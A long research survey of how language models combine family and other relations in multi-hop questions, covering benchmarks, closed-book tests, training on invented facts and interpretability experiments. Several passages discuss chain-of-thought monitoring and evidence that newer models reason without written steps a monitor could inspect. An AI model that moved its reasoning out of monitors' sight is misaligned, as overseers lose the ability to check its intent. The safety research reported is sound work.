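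Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models about every pair of people in one family of 11 members across four generations. The prompt stated 10 relations, from which the model had to infer the rest. The answers can contradict each other even when each one looks reasonable. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 called the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another.

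The paper reports "inconsistency" of 13.7% for GPT-4o, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.0% for o4-mini, which matches 14, 10 and 2 errors among 102 answers. Because the prompt determines every relation here, the formula that Lin and colleagues use becomes the ordinary error rate and doesn't measure contradictions separately. For example, if a model wrongly answered that Cora is Finn's aunt and that Finn is her nephew, the two answers would be consistent with each other, but both would count as errors.

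Most of the errors involved in-laws or a person's sex, which also cause trouble in CLUTRR's rules. All the answers came from a single family, so the test can't show how error rates vary between families.

### Where scores are near the ceiling

Short family puzzles are now close to solved when the text is clear and the model has enough tokens to reason. With 512 tokens, Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a home computer, missed two of Pashby's 500 ordinary problems and one of the nonsense ones. Even GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, named the right person for 98.8% of the English phrases with five relations in the Personal Relation Task. Tests this easy can still identify a model that fails badly, but they can't rank good ones, because scores of 99.6% and 99.8% on 500 questions differ by one answer.

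Models also score close to the maximum when building the graph from ordinary prose. NC-Bench's *Relationship tree* has them read literary text and produce a structured list of the characters' family ties and other relationships. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 97%, Gemini 4 Argon 95% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 94%. The task tests the reading step that seems to have caused many of the errors on CLUTRR, but not multi-hop reasoning.

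Long stories and large graphs leave more room for error. GPT-5.4 scores 60% on CLUTRR's longest chains, well short of a perfect score, although bad labels make a perfect score impossible and newer models have since appeared. The Graphwalks tests use abstract graphs instead of families. The prompt lists a graph's links, and the model has to return every node at a given number of steps from a starting node. GPT-5.2 has the top score, 94%, on LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* leaderboard, which covers prompts under 128,000 tokens.

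On LLM Stats' leaderboard for longer prompts, *Graphwalks BFS &gt;128k*, Claude Mythos Preview scores 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scores 45.4%. Each step follows the same rule at either length, but a longer prompt gives the model more links to search and often a longer list of nodes to return.

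## Tests in which the model must recall the facts and answer at once

In a test that is both closed-book and answer-only, the model has no facts in its prompt to refer to and can't write out intermediate steps. To name the brother of Finn's mother, it has to recall that Finn's mother is Cora, use that to recall that Cora's brother is Dan, and produce "Dan" as its first word.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why this may be hard for a *transformer*, the usual kind of language model. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and earlier research suggests that it stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact about Finn's mother is in layer 10 and the fact about Cora's brother is in layer 20. The model can identify Cora as Finn's mother in layer 10 and then look up her brother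 in layer 20. If the two facts are the other way round, the model has already passed the layer that stores the fact about her brother by the time it identifies her. Writing "Cora" before answering solves the problem, because the name becomes part of the input and goes through every layer.

Safety researchers care whether a model needs to write its steps down because developers often use one AI system to monitor another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the monitor reviews both the system's actions and its written reasoning. If hard tasks require written steps, a monitor can inspect those steps for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring but calls it imperfect and possibly fragile. A two-hop question is about the smallest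 test of whether a model needs written steps.

### Counting only the questions whose facts the model knows

A wrong answer about Finn's uncle could simply mean that the model never knew who Finn's mother was. Researchers therefore ask about each fact separately and count a multi-hop question only if the model got all its single facts right. If $K$ is the set of questions that pass this check and $C$ is the set of multi-hop questions answered correctly, then

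$$\text{conditional score} = \frac{|C \cap K|}{|K|}.$$

Some papers report the *compositionality gap* instead, which is the share of the questions in $K$ that the model gets wrong.

The drawback is that each model ends up with a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 200 questions about famous people and 800 about obscure ones.

| Model | Famous: facts known | Famous: answered correctly | Obscure: facts known | Obscure: answered correctly | Conditional score |
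|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100/200 = 50% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 400 | 120 | 240/600 = 40% |

Model B does better on the famous people and answers more than twice as many questions overall, but its conditional score is lower because it also recalls facts about obscure people. A fairer comparison uses only the 200 questions whose facts both models recall, where B leads by 60% to 50%.

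The check also favours well-known facts, which are more likely to appear together in a single document, and it removes a larger share of questions as chains get longer. If a model has an independent 90% chance of recalling each fact, it will recall all the facts needed for 81% of two-fact questions but only 43% of eight-fact questions.

A model can also get a single fact right by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore required models to answer each sub-question correctly and to answer consistently across several wordings of each fact. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the questions that passed the first check failed the second. Checking only the sub-answers overstated the models' failure to combine facts by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

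The 390 questions are about historical dates, and each needs between 2 and 11 facts. Three of the models knew a similar share of the facts but scored very differently on questions that needed two facts.

| Model | Facts known reliably (%) | Two-fact questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9 | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0 | 9 of 19 |

Yu and colleagues link the difference to training. Qwen3 was trained on problems with rewards for correct answers, while DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. The two also started from different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The samples are also small. A difference of 0 of 17 against 9 of 19 would rarely arise by chance, but a model that fails one question in eight would still get all 17 right about 10% of the time.

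These two-fact questions ask which of two events came first. The model has to recall and compare two dates, but neither date helps it find the other, so there is no bridge entity and the questions aren't two-hop in the usual sense. On questions that needed about six facts, every model that knew enough of the facts to be measured failed at least 67% of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a third and a fifth.

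Yu and colleagues had also written kinship questions about fictional people, but they left them out of the closed-book test because no model had learned any of the facts. Anyone who wants a closed-book test of kinship has to either train the model on an invented family first or use real facts and deal with whatever was already in the model's training data.

### Real facts that don't appear in the same document

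*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* uses a dataset called SOCRATES, which includes a question only if its anchor and its answer seem never to have appeared in the same document. The researchers began with about 100,000 test cases made from pairs of Wikidata facts. They couldn't inspect the private training data of most models, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They dropped a question if any name for its anchor appeared in the same document as any name for its answer.

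This doesn't stop a model from guessing a common answer, so when scoring, the researchers also excluded questions that a model might answer without using the anchor, and responses in which the model wrote out the bridge entity. By these standards, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered with shortcuts.

The filtering left 7,232 questions, spread very unevenly over four kinds of bridge entity.

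| Bridge entity | Example of a question | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born? | 6,975 |
| Country | What is the national anthem of the country where a given university is? | 166 |
| University | Who founded the university where a given person was an undergraduate? | 58 |
| City | In what year did a given person's birth city host the Eurovision Song Contest? | 33 |

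The best of 41 models had a conditional score of about 80% when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An overall average would hide this difference because there are 42 times as many year questions as country questions. A model with exactly those two scores, and knowledge of all the facts, would average under 7% across both types.

The score for countries stayed high when the researchers used Google to extend their search for shared documents to the whole web. But a university's name may be so closely tied to its country that a model needs no separate step to recall the country. Although the researchers left out universities whose names give the country away, such as the University of Washington, a model could make the same connection for a famous university with a less obvious name. If so, the country questions are closer to one hop than two, while recalling the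 exact year of someone's birth is a separate step.

Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones at these questions when they answered without written steps. When models wrote out their steps, scores rose much more with size and depended much less on the kind of bridge.

### Joining facts through numbers

Another way to avoid shared documents is to join facts that nobody has a reason to connect. An example is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The model has to recall Tesla's age at death, which is the bridge, and then the element with that atomic number. The next hop can also use a number, as in a question about the flower of the US state that was the 26th to join the union.

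One dataset of this kind uses ages at death, atomic numbers, seats in state legislatures and award winners. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score less than 5%. The dataset also avoids phrases that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase is so common in text that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would remove a hop.

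| Model | Text added after the question | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | none | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | numbers from 1 to 300 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | numbers from 1 to 300 | 60 | 34 |

The older GPT-4 got 9.7% at two hops and 3.9% at three. At four hops, every model tested scored at or near chance.

The added numbers are *filler tokens*, which are unrelated to the question. They help because the model performs computation on every token it reads, so a longer prompt allows more computation before it has to answer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Neither method adds written reasoning that a monitor could inspect. Because an answer-only score can change a lot with the format of the prompt, results are hard to compare across papers that don't report the format.

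The selection problem is small here because the facts are well known. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. When the prompt listed all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, it answered every three-hop question correctly without writing out steps, so recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

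Gemini's scores up to three hops are consistent with a fixed success rate for connecting one fact to the next. At a rate of 60%, it should get $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%. The same rate predicts 22% at four hops, but the actual score was near chance. This looks more like a limit on how many lookups fit into one pass through the layers than a steady loss at each hop.

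Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test supplied the start of the model's response and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone unnoticed, although the poor four-hop scores suggest it had little effect. The results also depend on the choice of facts. On better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

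### Training a model on invented facts

Balesni and colleagues instead taught models invented facts. They made up 693 sets, each with two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

They divided the sets into two groups. For 450 of them, the training material included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions became the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training items:

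$$30 \times (450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) = 68{,}580.$$

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer at once, all four performed at chance. Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for cities shuffled at random among the questions, so the models weren't close to the right answers.

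The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training one range of layers on the first facts and a later range on the second facts, but the model still failed. Adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally also failed.

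Llama did answer some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document, but this may not be two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that Russ and Showing then occur close together in the training text, so the model can learn to connect them directly and skip Hay.

A better test joins an invented fact to a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language (Martin Odersky). Nothing in Llama's training data linked the fictional person to Odersky, so it had to combine the two facts. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it could answer only when it recalled both facts, it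 answered roughly 31% (0.20 / 0.65) of the questions for which it recalled both.

Twenty percent is low but well above chance. The first experiment alone would have suggested that these models can't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may pass a test on real facts without combining them, because it has seen them together or memorised the answer. It may also fail a test on invented facts only because it learned them in an unnatural way.

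### Does failure on invented facts say anything about real ones?

There are some reasons to think it does. The models could use the invented facts in written reasoning, so they had learned more than a set of sentences. Facts learned in fine-tuning (the extra training used in these experiments) and in *pretraining* (the main training on huge amounts of text) also share at least one weakness. In both cases, researchers have found that a model that learns "A is B" often can't recall that B is A.

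But Llama's success with Scala is strong evidence against a general inability. The fact about the fictional person was as artificial as the one about Russ, yet the model still used it as a first hop. The obstacle therefore seems to involve the bridge entity or the second fact.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a bridge entity in two ways. Hay is an output when the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, and an input when it learns where Hay was born. If the two representations don't match, finding Hay doesn't help the model look up Hay's birthplace. Scala appears in many documents and in both roles, so the model may have learned a representation of it that works for either, whereas Hay appears in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues don't claim to have explained the difference, and they didn't test whether adding more facts about Hay would remove it.

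Practice with the particular facts may also matter. In a related experiment on invented data, a model could combine two facts only if it had already trained on one question that used the first fact as its first hop and another that used the second fact as its second hop. Learning to do this took roughly twice as much of the model's storage capacity as learning the single facts alone, as if it had to learn each fact twice. In Balesni and colleagues' test, the model would have had no such practice with either fact about Russ and Hay. But there was no such practice with the invented facts in the Scala experiment either, so lack of practice can't be a complete explanation.

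I expect the failure to carry over to facts that a model has seen only a few times and in isolation, such as the names of a company's new employees. We can infer much less from it about famous people and places. The models in the experiment were also either small or from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro's results with numbers suggest that later models are better at combining facts from pretraining.

A model trained on Finn's family one sentence at a time will therefore probably score near zero on questions about the family, but that score isn't a good measure of its general ability. Linking the invented people to real ones gives a more informative test. For instance, the designer could teach the model that Finn's favourite composer is Mozart, then ask where Finn's favourite composer was born.

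### Measurements from late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains without writing out the steps. An informal comparison ran each of 24 handwritten prompts at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts lead to the same chemical element. In the shortest, the model starts from Belgrade and has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three add earlier steps that lead to Belgrade.

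| Starting point | What the model must find first | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | nothing | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | its farthest-downstream capital | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | the longest river through the city, then the capital | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein | his birth city, then the river and the capital | 20 | 0 |

All four versions have the same answer, so a model that always guessed it would do equally well on each. Astra's decline suggests that the extra steps lowered its accuracy, although the longer wording may have contributed. The percentages come from repeating a few prompts that the experimenter singled out as especially instructive. They cover only one chain, so they don't measure how often Astra succeeds on chains in general.

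*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks that allow no written reasoning, including one called n-hop look-up. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The post also estimates the model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Its rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted a horizon of only about 7 minutes by 2028.

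AISI measured the same ability with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that take such students about 6 minutes.

These times can't be converted into a number of hops. Someone who knew all the facts could probably get from Einstein to the element in under two minutes, yet Astra usually failed. A model may be able to do much of the work in a long mathematics problem in parallel, but it has to finish each hop in a chain before it can start the next.

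OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower *perplexity* after pretraining, which means that the model predicts text more accurately. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and notes reports that Astra is a *looped* transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. Looping could help with the layer-order problem, because a model that found the bridge entity too late in one pass could look up the second fact in the next. It isn't known whether looping accounts for Astra's improvement.

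If pretraining is the main cause, models should keep getting better at unwritten reasoning even if no developer aims for it. OpenAI expects that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are already weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

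## Evidence from inside the models

A model that correctly names Dan as the brother of Finn's mother may have first identified the mother, Cora. It may instead have guessed, or picked the only man in the story with a sister. The score is the same in each case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to find out which process it used.

### Reading activations and changing them

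At every layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Researchers study these activations in two ways.

A *probe* reads information out of a model's activations. For example, a researcher could save the activations at phrases like "the mother of Finn" and train a simple classifier to predict the mother's name from them. If the classifier also works on new questions, the activations contain information about who the mother is, but the model may not use that information to answer.

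An *intervention* changes a model's activations to measure the effect on its answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a common method called *activation patching*. Researchers save the activations from a run with the correct input, then run the model on a corrupted input and replace some of its activations with the saved ones. If the correct answer returns, those saved activations carried information needed to produce it.

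Patching can also test whether a model uses a particular bridge entity. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's representation of Cora with one of Hana. If the answer changes from Dan to Hana's brother, the model was probably using that representation to find the brother. If it changes to an unrelated name, the patch may only have disrupted the computation.

### Looking for the bridge entity

Yang and colleagues tried both approaches in 2024 on three LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they took the activations at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted them into word probabilities, as the model does after its last layer. They then checked whether "Stevie" was more probable with this prompt than with one that mentioned the singer of "Thriller" instead. At the best layer, this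 was true for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

To test the second hop, they nudged the activations in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so performance on this hop didn't improve with model size.

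In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. However, the tests' separate success rates were 71% and 64%, so both would succeed for about 45% of prompts even if the two results were unrelated. The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question, such as those about the president of the country with a given national anthem.

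Neither test is conclusive. "Stevie" is a natural next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'", so the first test may partly measure ordinary word prediction. The second counts even the smallest movement in the right direction. The prompts also lacked the safeguard that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* later added against anchors and answers that share a document. But Yang and colleagues followed only one possible route through the model, so they may have underestimated how often it combined the facts.

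A model can also identify the bridge entity in a layer too late to use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which improved performance on multi-hop questions. This fits the layer-order problem described earlier, because the copied activations can pass again through the layers that store the second fact.

In other cases, the model finds the bridge entity but represents it in a form that the second hop can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that, on combinations absent from training, the model couldn't use the result of the first hop to start the second. The researchers addressed this by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as Cora → Cora. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a model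 may represent the same entity differently as an output and as an input.

### Moving Eve into another family

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, three Princeton researchers studied how models store relations they have just read in a prompt. They tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 settings included family trees, company hierarchies, age comparisons and gene networks. Each prompt stated two facts about three entities, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

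Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. In contrast, Pashby's nonsense words for *relations* often lowered accuracy.

The main experiment used pairs of prompts like these:

- Control: Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Donor: Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.

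The researchers recorded the activations for both prompts. In the control family, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", across all layers, and left everything else in the two sentences unchanged. They then asked the model who Eve's mother was.

If the model stores "has mother Daisy" as part of its representation of Eve, the transplant would bring that information along, and the model should answer "Daisy". If the model instead stores Eve's name separately from her place in the family, Eve would take over Beth's place, and the model should answer "Alice".

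The answer was "Alice". In Gemma 3 27B, the model that the paper uses as its main example, the probability of "Daisy" barely rose.

After the transplant, the model also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and that Carol was still Alice's granddaughter. It had apparently stored the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second as the same person, and Eve had taken that person's place. The previous result alone could mean that the transplant worked like a text edit, as if the prompt now read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol," but Eve has no daughter in that text. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names now belonged to the same place in the family. The pattern was similar in every setting and model tested, provided the model could do the task.

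A second experiment suggested that models combine a name and a place by adding them:

$$\text{activations} \approx \text{name vector} + \text{place vector}.$$

The researchers recorded the model's activations for Daisy when she was the grandmother in one family and the granddaughter in another. Subtracting one set from the other removes her name and leaves the difference between her places in the two families. In most settings, adding this difference to Alice's activations and subtracting it from Carol's made the model behave as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

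#### Separate pairs or a position in the whole family

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while it reads the prompt. It could also store the two mother–daughter pairs separately and combine them only when a question requires it. To find out which, the researchers used two prompts that differ in their first fact:

- Control: Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
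- Donor: Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the control prompt and her sister in the donor prompt. The researchers replaced the control's activations for "has daughter Carol" with the donor's. If these activations store only the link from Beth to Carol, the replacement should not change the model's answer, because both prompts contain that link. If they store Carol's position in the whole family, the model should now answer that Carol is Alice's sister.

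Carol usually remained Alice's granddaughter. The models therefore seem to store relations mainly as pairs and combine them when a question requires it.

The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as if Carol were Alice's sister and others as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter. The swap also disrupted its answer about Beth and Carol, whose relationship is the same in both prompts. The model may have combined some of the relations while reading. The researchers don't know why it relied on these combined relations for only some questions.

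Editing the model also produced false memories that worked in only one direction. After one edit, the model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. Finding a person's place in the family tree from a name therefore seems to use different stored information from finding a name from a place. A benchmark that tests each relation in only one direction would miss this kind of inconsistency.

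These are some of the strongest results on how models represent invented families, but the families have only three members, the longest chain has two links, and the prompts have no distractors. The largest model studied is Llama 3.1 70B, which is far behind today's best models. A model that handles two pairs this way may use a different method for ten pairs.

### Relations as distances and directions

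In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations represent the relations in a prompt in a simple geometric form. Their probe maps each entity's activations to a point. The distance between two points should reflect how many links separate the entities, and the direction should show the type of relation. They tested this on family trees, metro maps, layouts of objects, ordered variables and social interactions.

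The probe worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. Its correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distance and between 0.50 and 0.70 for type of relation. Both correlations were near zero in a randomly initialised copy of the network, so the probe was detecting something the model had learned. The scores fell as the number of entities grew.

A family tree can't fit this scheme exactly. If "mother of" is always the same step in the same direction, Cora and Dan must be at the same point, because both are one such step from Ada. Finn's mother's father and his father's mother would also share a point, because taking the same two steps in either order leads to the same place. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore tested whether the scheme holds approximately over short distances.

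Some of the probe's success on family trees may come from names that reveal a person's sex. Its scores for relation type were already fairly high in the early layers, which the paper attributes to these names. A probe can use them to tell "mother" from "father" without any information about who is related to whom.

There is also some causal evidence. Adding one of the probe's directions to the activations for the correct answer changed the probability of that answer, with the largest effects in the middle layers. The experiment compared each direction with its opposite, but an unrelated direction of the same size would have been a useful further control. Errors in relation type were also associated with lower scores for the correct answer, but errors in distance weren't, so the evidence that the model uses distances is weaker.

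### Training on a thousand invented families

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew every fact the models had seen. They invented 1,000 families, each with 10 people and 36 facts. These numbers fit a couple with a son and a daughter who each marry and have a son and a daughter of their own.

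For half the families, the researchers withheld all 12 facts about mothers and fathers. A model could still infer these from the facts about sons and daughters if it had learned from the other families how the relations correspond. This tests whether a model that learns "A is B" can infer "B is A", which is usually difficult for models.

They trained 27 models of 206 million parameters with different amounts of *weight decay*, which discourages large parameter values. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, the models did poorly on the withheld facts. At 1.0 or above, some models got nearly all of the withheld facts right, while others still failed.

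To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$. The matrix gives a score to any pair of people, with activations $s$ and $o$:

$$f_r(s,o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o.$$

The score should be close to 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because $s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$, transposing the matrix reverses the relation, so the transposed matrix for "husband" should work for "wife". Multiplying two matrices should combine their relations, so the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should give the one for "father".

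In a successful model, the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers and did well on both the reversal and combination tests. In an unsuccessful model, their accuracy was often close to one third, which is the accuracy possible from knowing only the family name and the relation.

The algebra is simple partly because the families are simple. Reversing "sister" gives "brother" only because each pair of siblings is a boy and a girl. Families with two sisters, or with a mother whose husband isn't her child's father, would need more complicated rules.

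Kim and colleagues then edited single facts by giving a woman a new husband and training the model briefly on the change. A consistent model should also update the new husband's wife and the children's father. Both kinds of model learned the new husband, but only those that had done well on the withheld facts usually updated the related facts. Across models, the accuracy of the matrices strongly predicted how well edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$). This is a correlation, so another difference between the models could explain both.

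Kim and colleagues read relations most accurately with the matrices in layers 6 to 9, but their edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4. They leave open whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

### Readable information that the model may not use

Some information that a probe can read may be a by-product of the computation. The model may have produced it while predicting the next word or kept it from an earlier step, and may reach the answer without using it.

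*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example in questions about real facts. The researchers took activations from one prompt and inserted them into another that had the model describe what they represented. The table shows the average earliest layer at which the researchers could read each entity in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly.

| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the anchor | Answer, read at the end of the question |
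|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared well before the answer, as expected if the model works through the chain in order, but on four-hop questions the answer appeared first. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after Liu and colleagues filtered them. Another model, GPT-J, didn't show this reversal in its averages.

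Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question can make an answer appear early. This answer could be read from the early activations at the end of the question, but disturbing those activations affected Llama 3 much less than disturbing those at the anchor, so Llama 3 doesn't seem to have relied on the early answer much. In the weaker GPT-J, disturbing the early activations at the end of the question had the larger effect.

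These results also show why success on short chains doesn't establish how a model handles long ones. Someone who had studied only two-hop questions would have seen the expected order and might have assumed that longer chains followed it too. But a longer chain may need more lookups than fit into one pass through the layers, so the model may rely more on associations or fail altogether.

A model can follow a long chain internally if its design and training suit the task. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues studied small models that run the same four layers repeatedly in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026). The models had learned a set of invented facts and answered questions about chains of those facts. Probes could read the bridge entities in the order of the chain, but the researchers didn't treat this as proof that the models used them.

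Replacing part of the activations for a bridge entity in ten-hop chains redirected the entities that came next and changed the final answer. When the replacement activations came from a chain that had reached the *same* entity by a different relation, and the remaining relations matched, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases.

For the question about Finn's uncle, the equivalent control would replace Cora, identified as "the mother of Finn", with Cora identified as "the wife of Eli". If the model uses only her identity for the next hop, the answer should still be Dan. This is good evidence that these small models used the bridge entities, though it doesn't show that a general-purpose language model would do the same.

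### Why invented graphs help

The effect of an intervention is hard to predict when the question is about real people. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer partway through a computation. The model may not have learned who that singer's mother is, or may associate the singer directly with the answer, so if the output doesn't change as expected, there are several possible reasons.

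In an invented family, a program can compute the answer that should follow from each change. It can also generate two routes to the same person, or two families for which competing explanations predict different answers, as in the experiment with Alice and Eve.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this control to test the steps that models write down. Its prompts list facts about entities with made-up names. For every hop, the researchers prepared a version of the prompt with one fact changed, so they knew the new intermediate entity and the answer that should follow from it. As controls, they patched activations into an unrelated part of the text and tried entities that weren't in the current list of facts.

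The patches had the largest effect in the early and middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. The test used only runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The results therefore provide little evidence about why the models failed on the other runs.

The same approach could extend the experiment with Alice, Beth and Carol to longer chains. A program could generate families of six generations, add distractors and change a single early link. Researchers could then replace the activations for the last person. The answer would stay the same, however long the chain, if the model still stored only pairs, but would change if the model had switched to storing each person's position in the whole family.

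## Whether results carry over to real documents and tasks

A model that can name Finn's uncle from a few clearly stated facts may still fail to find an heir in a lawyer's file. A letter in the file might refer to Dan as "your uncle D.", two records might give different names for Finn's mother, and the file might never state that Cora and Dan were siblings. The lawyer's question might be as vague as "Is there anyone on the mother's side?" A benchmark set in an invented world usually removes all these difficulties, but it also removes the help a model can get from prior knowledge of the people and places in the documents.

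A high score on newly generated family trees is good evidence that a model can combine relations when the facts are complete, consistent and clearly worded. Showing that it will also do so in ordinary work requires separate evidence. Models may do worse on real documents because relations go unstated, as many of ENTLORE's unanswered questions suggest, or better because they recognise the names.

### SynthWorlds: the same pages with different names

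*SynthWorlds* measures how much familiar names help language models. Its researchers took a connected part of Wikidata with 161,000 facts, had a language model invent a new name for every named entity, and shifted every date by 39 years. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style page about each entity under its invented name, and a further step put the real names and dates back. Writing the invented version first made the model less likely to add memorized facts.

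The resulting dataset has more than 6,000 pairs of pages that differ only in names and dates. In one pair, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. Related names change together, so Vancouver becomes Metronis and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. The researchers also told a model that each invented page disguised a real entity and dropped the page if the model guessed which one. Two people then compared 798 facts with the pages and found that 98.8% were present and none contradicted the text.

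There are 1,200 pairs of questions, and each question combines two to four facts from different pages. Some follow a single chain, like most questions about Finn's family. Others have branches that meet. One asks for an organisation that employs Johann Bernoulli's doctoral student and has Alexander Todd's doctoral adviser as a member. The solver has to identify both people before looking for the organisation.

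If $P_R$ is a model's score with real names and $P_S$ is its score with invented ones, the *knowledge advantage gap* is

$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S.$$

The researchers measured it under four conditions. A model received no documents, searched once before answering, alternated between searching and reasoning, or received ten pages that included all the ones it needed. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

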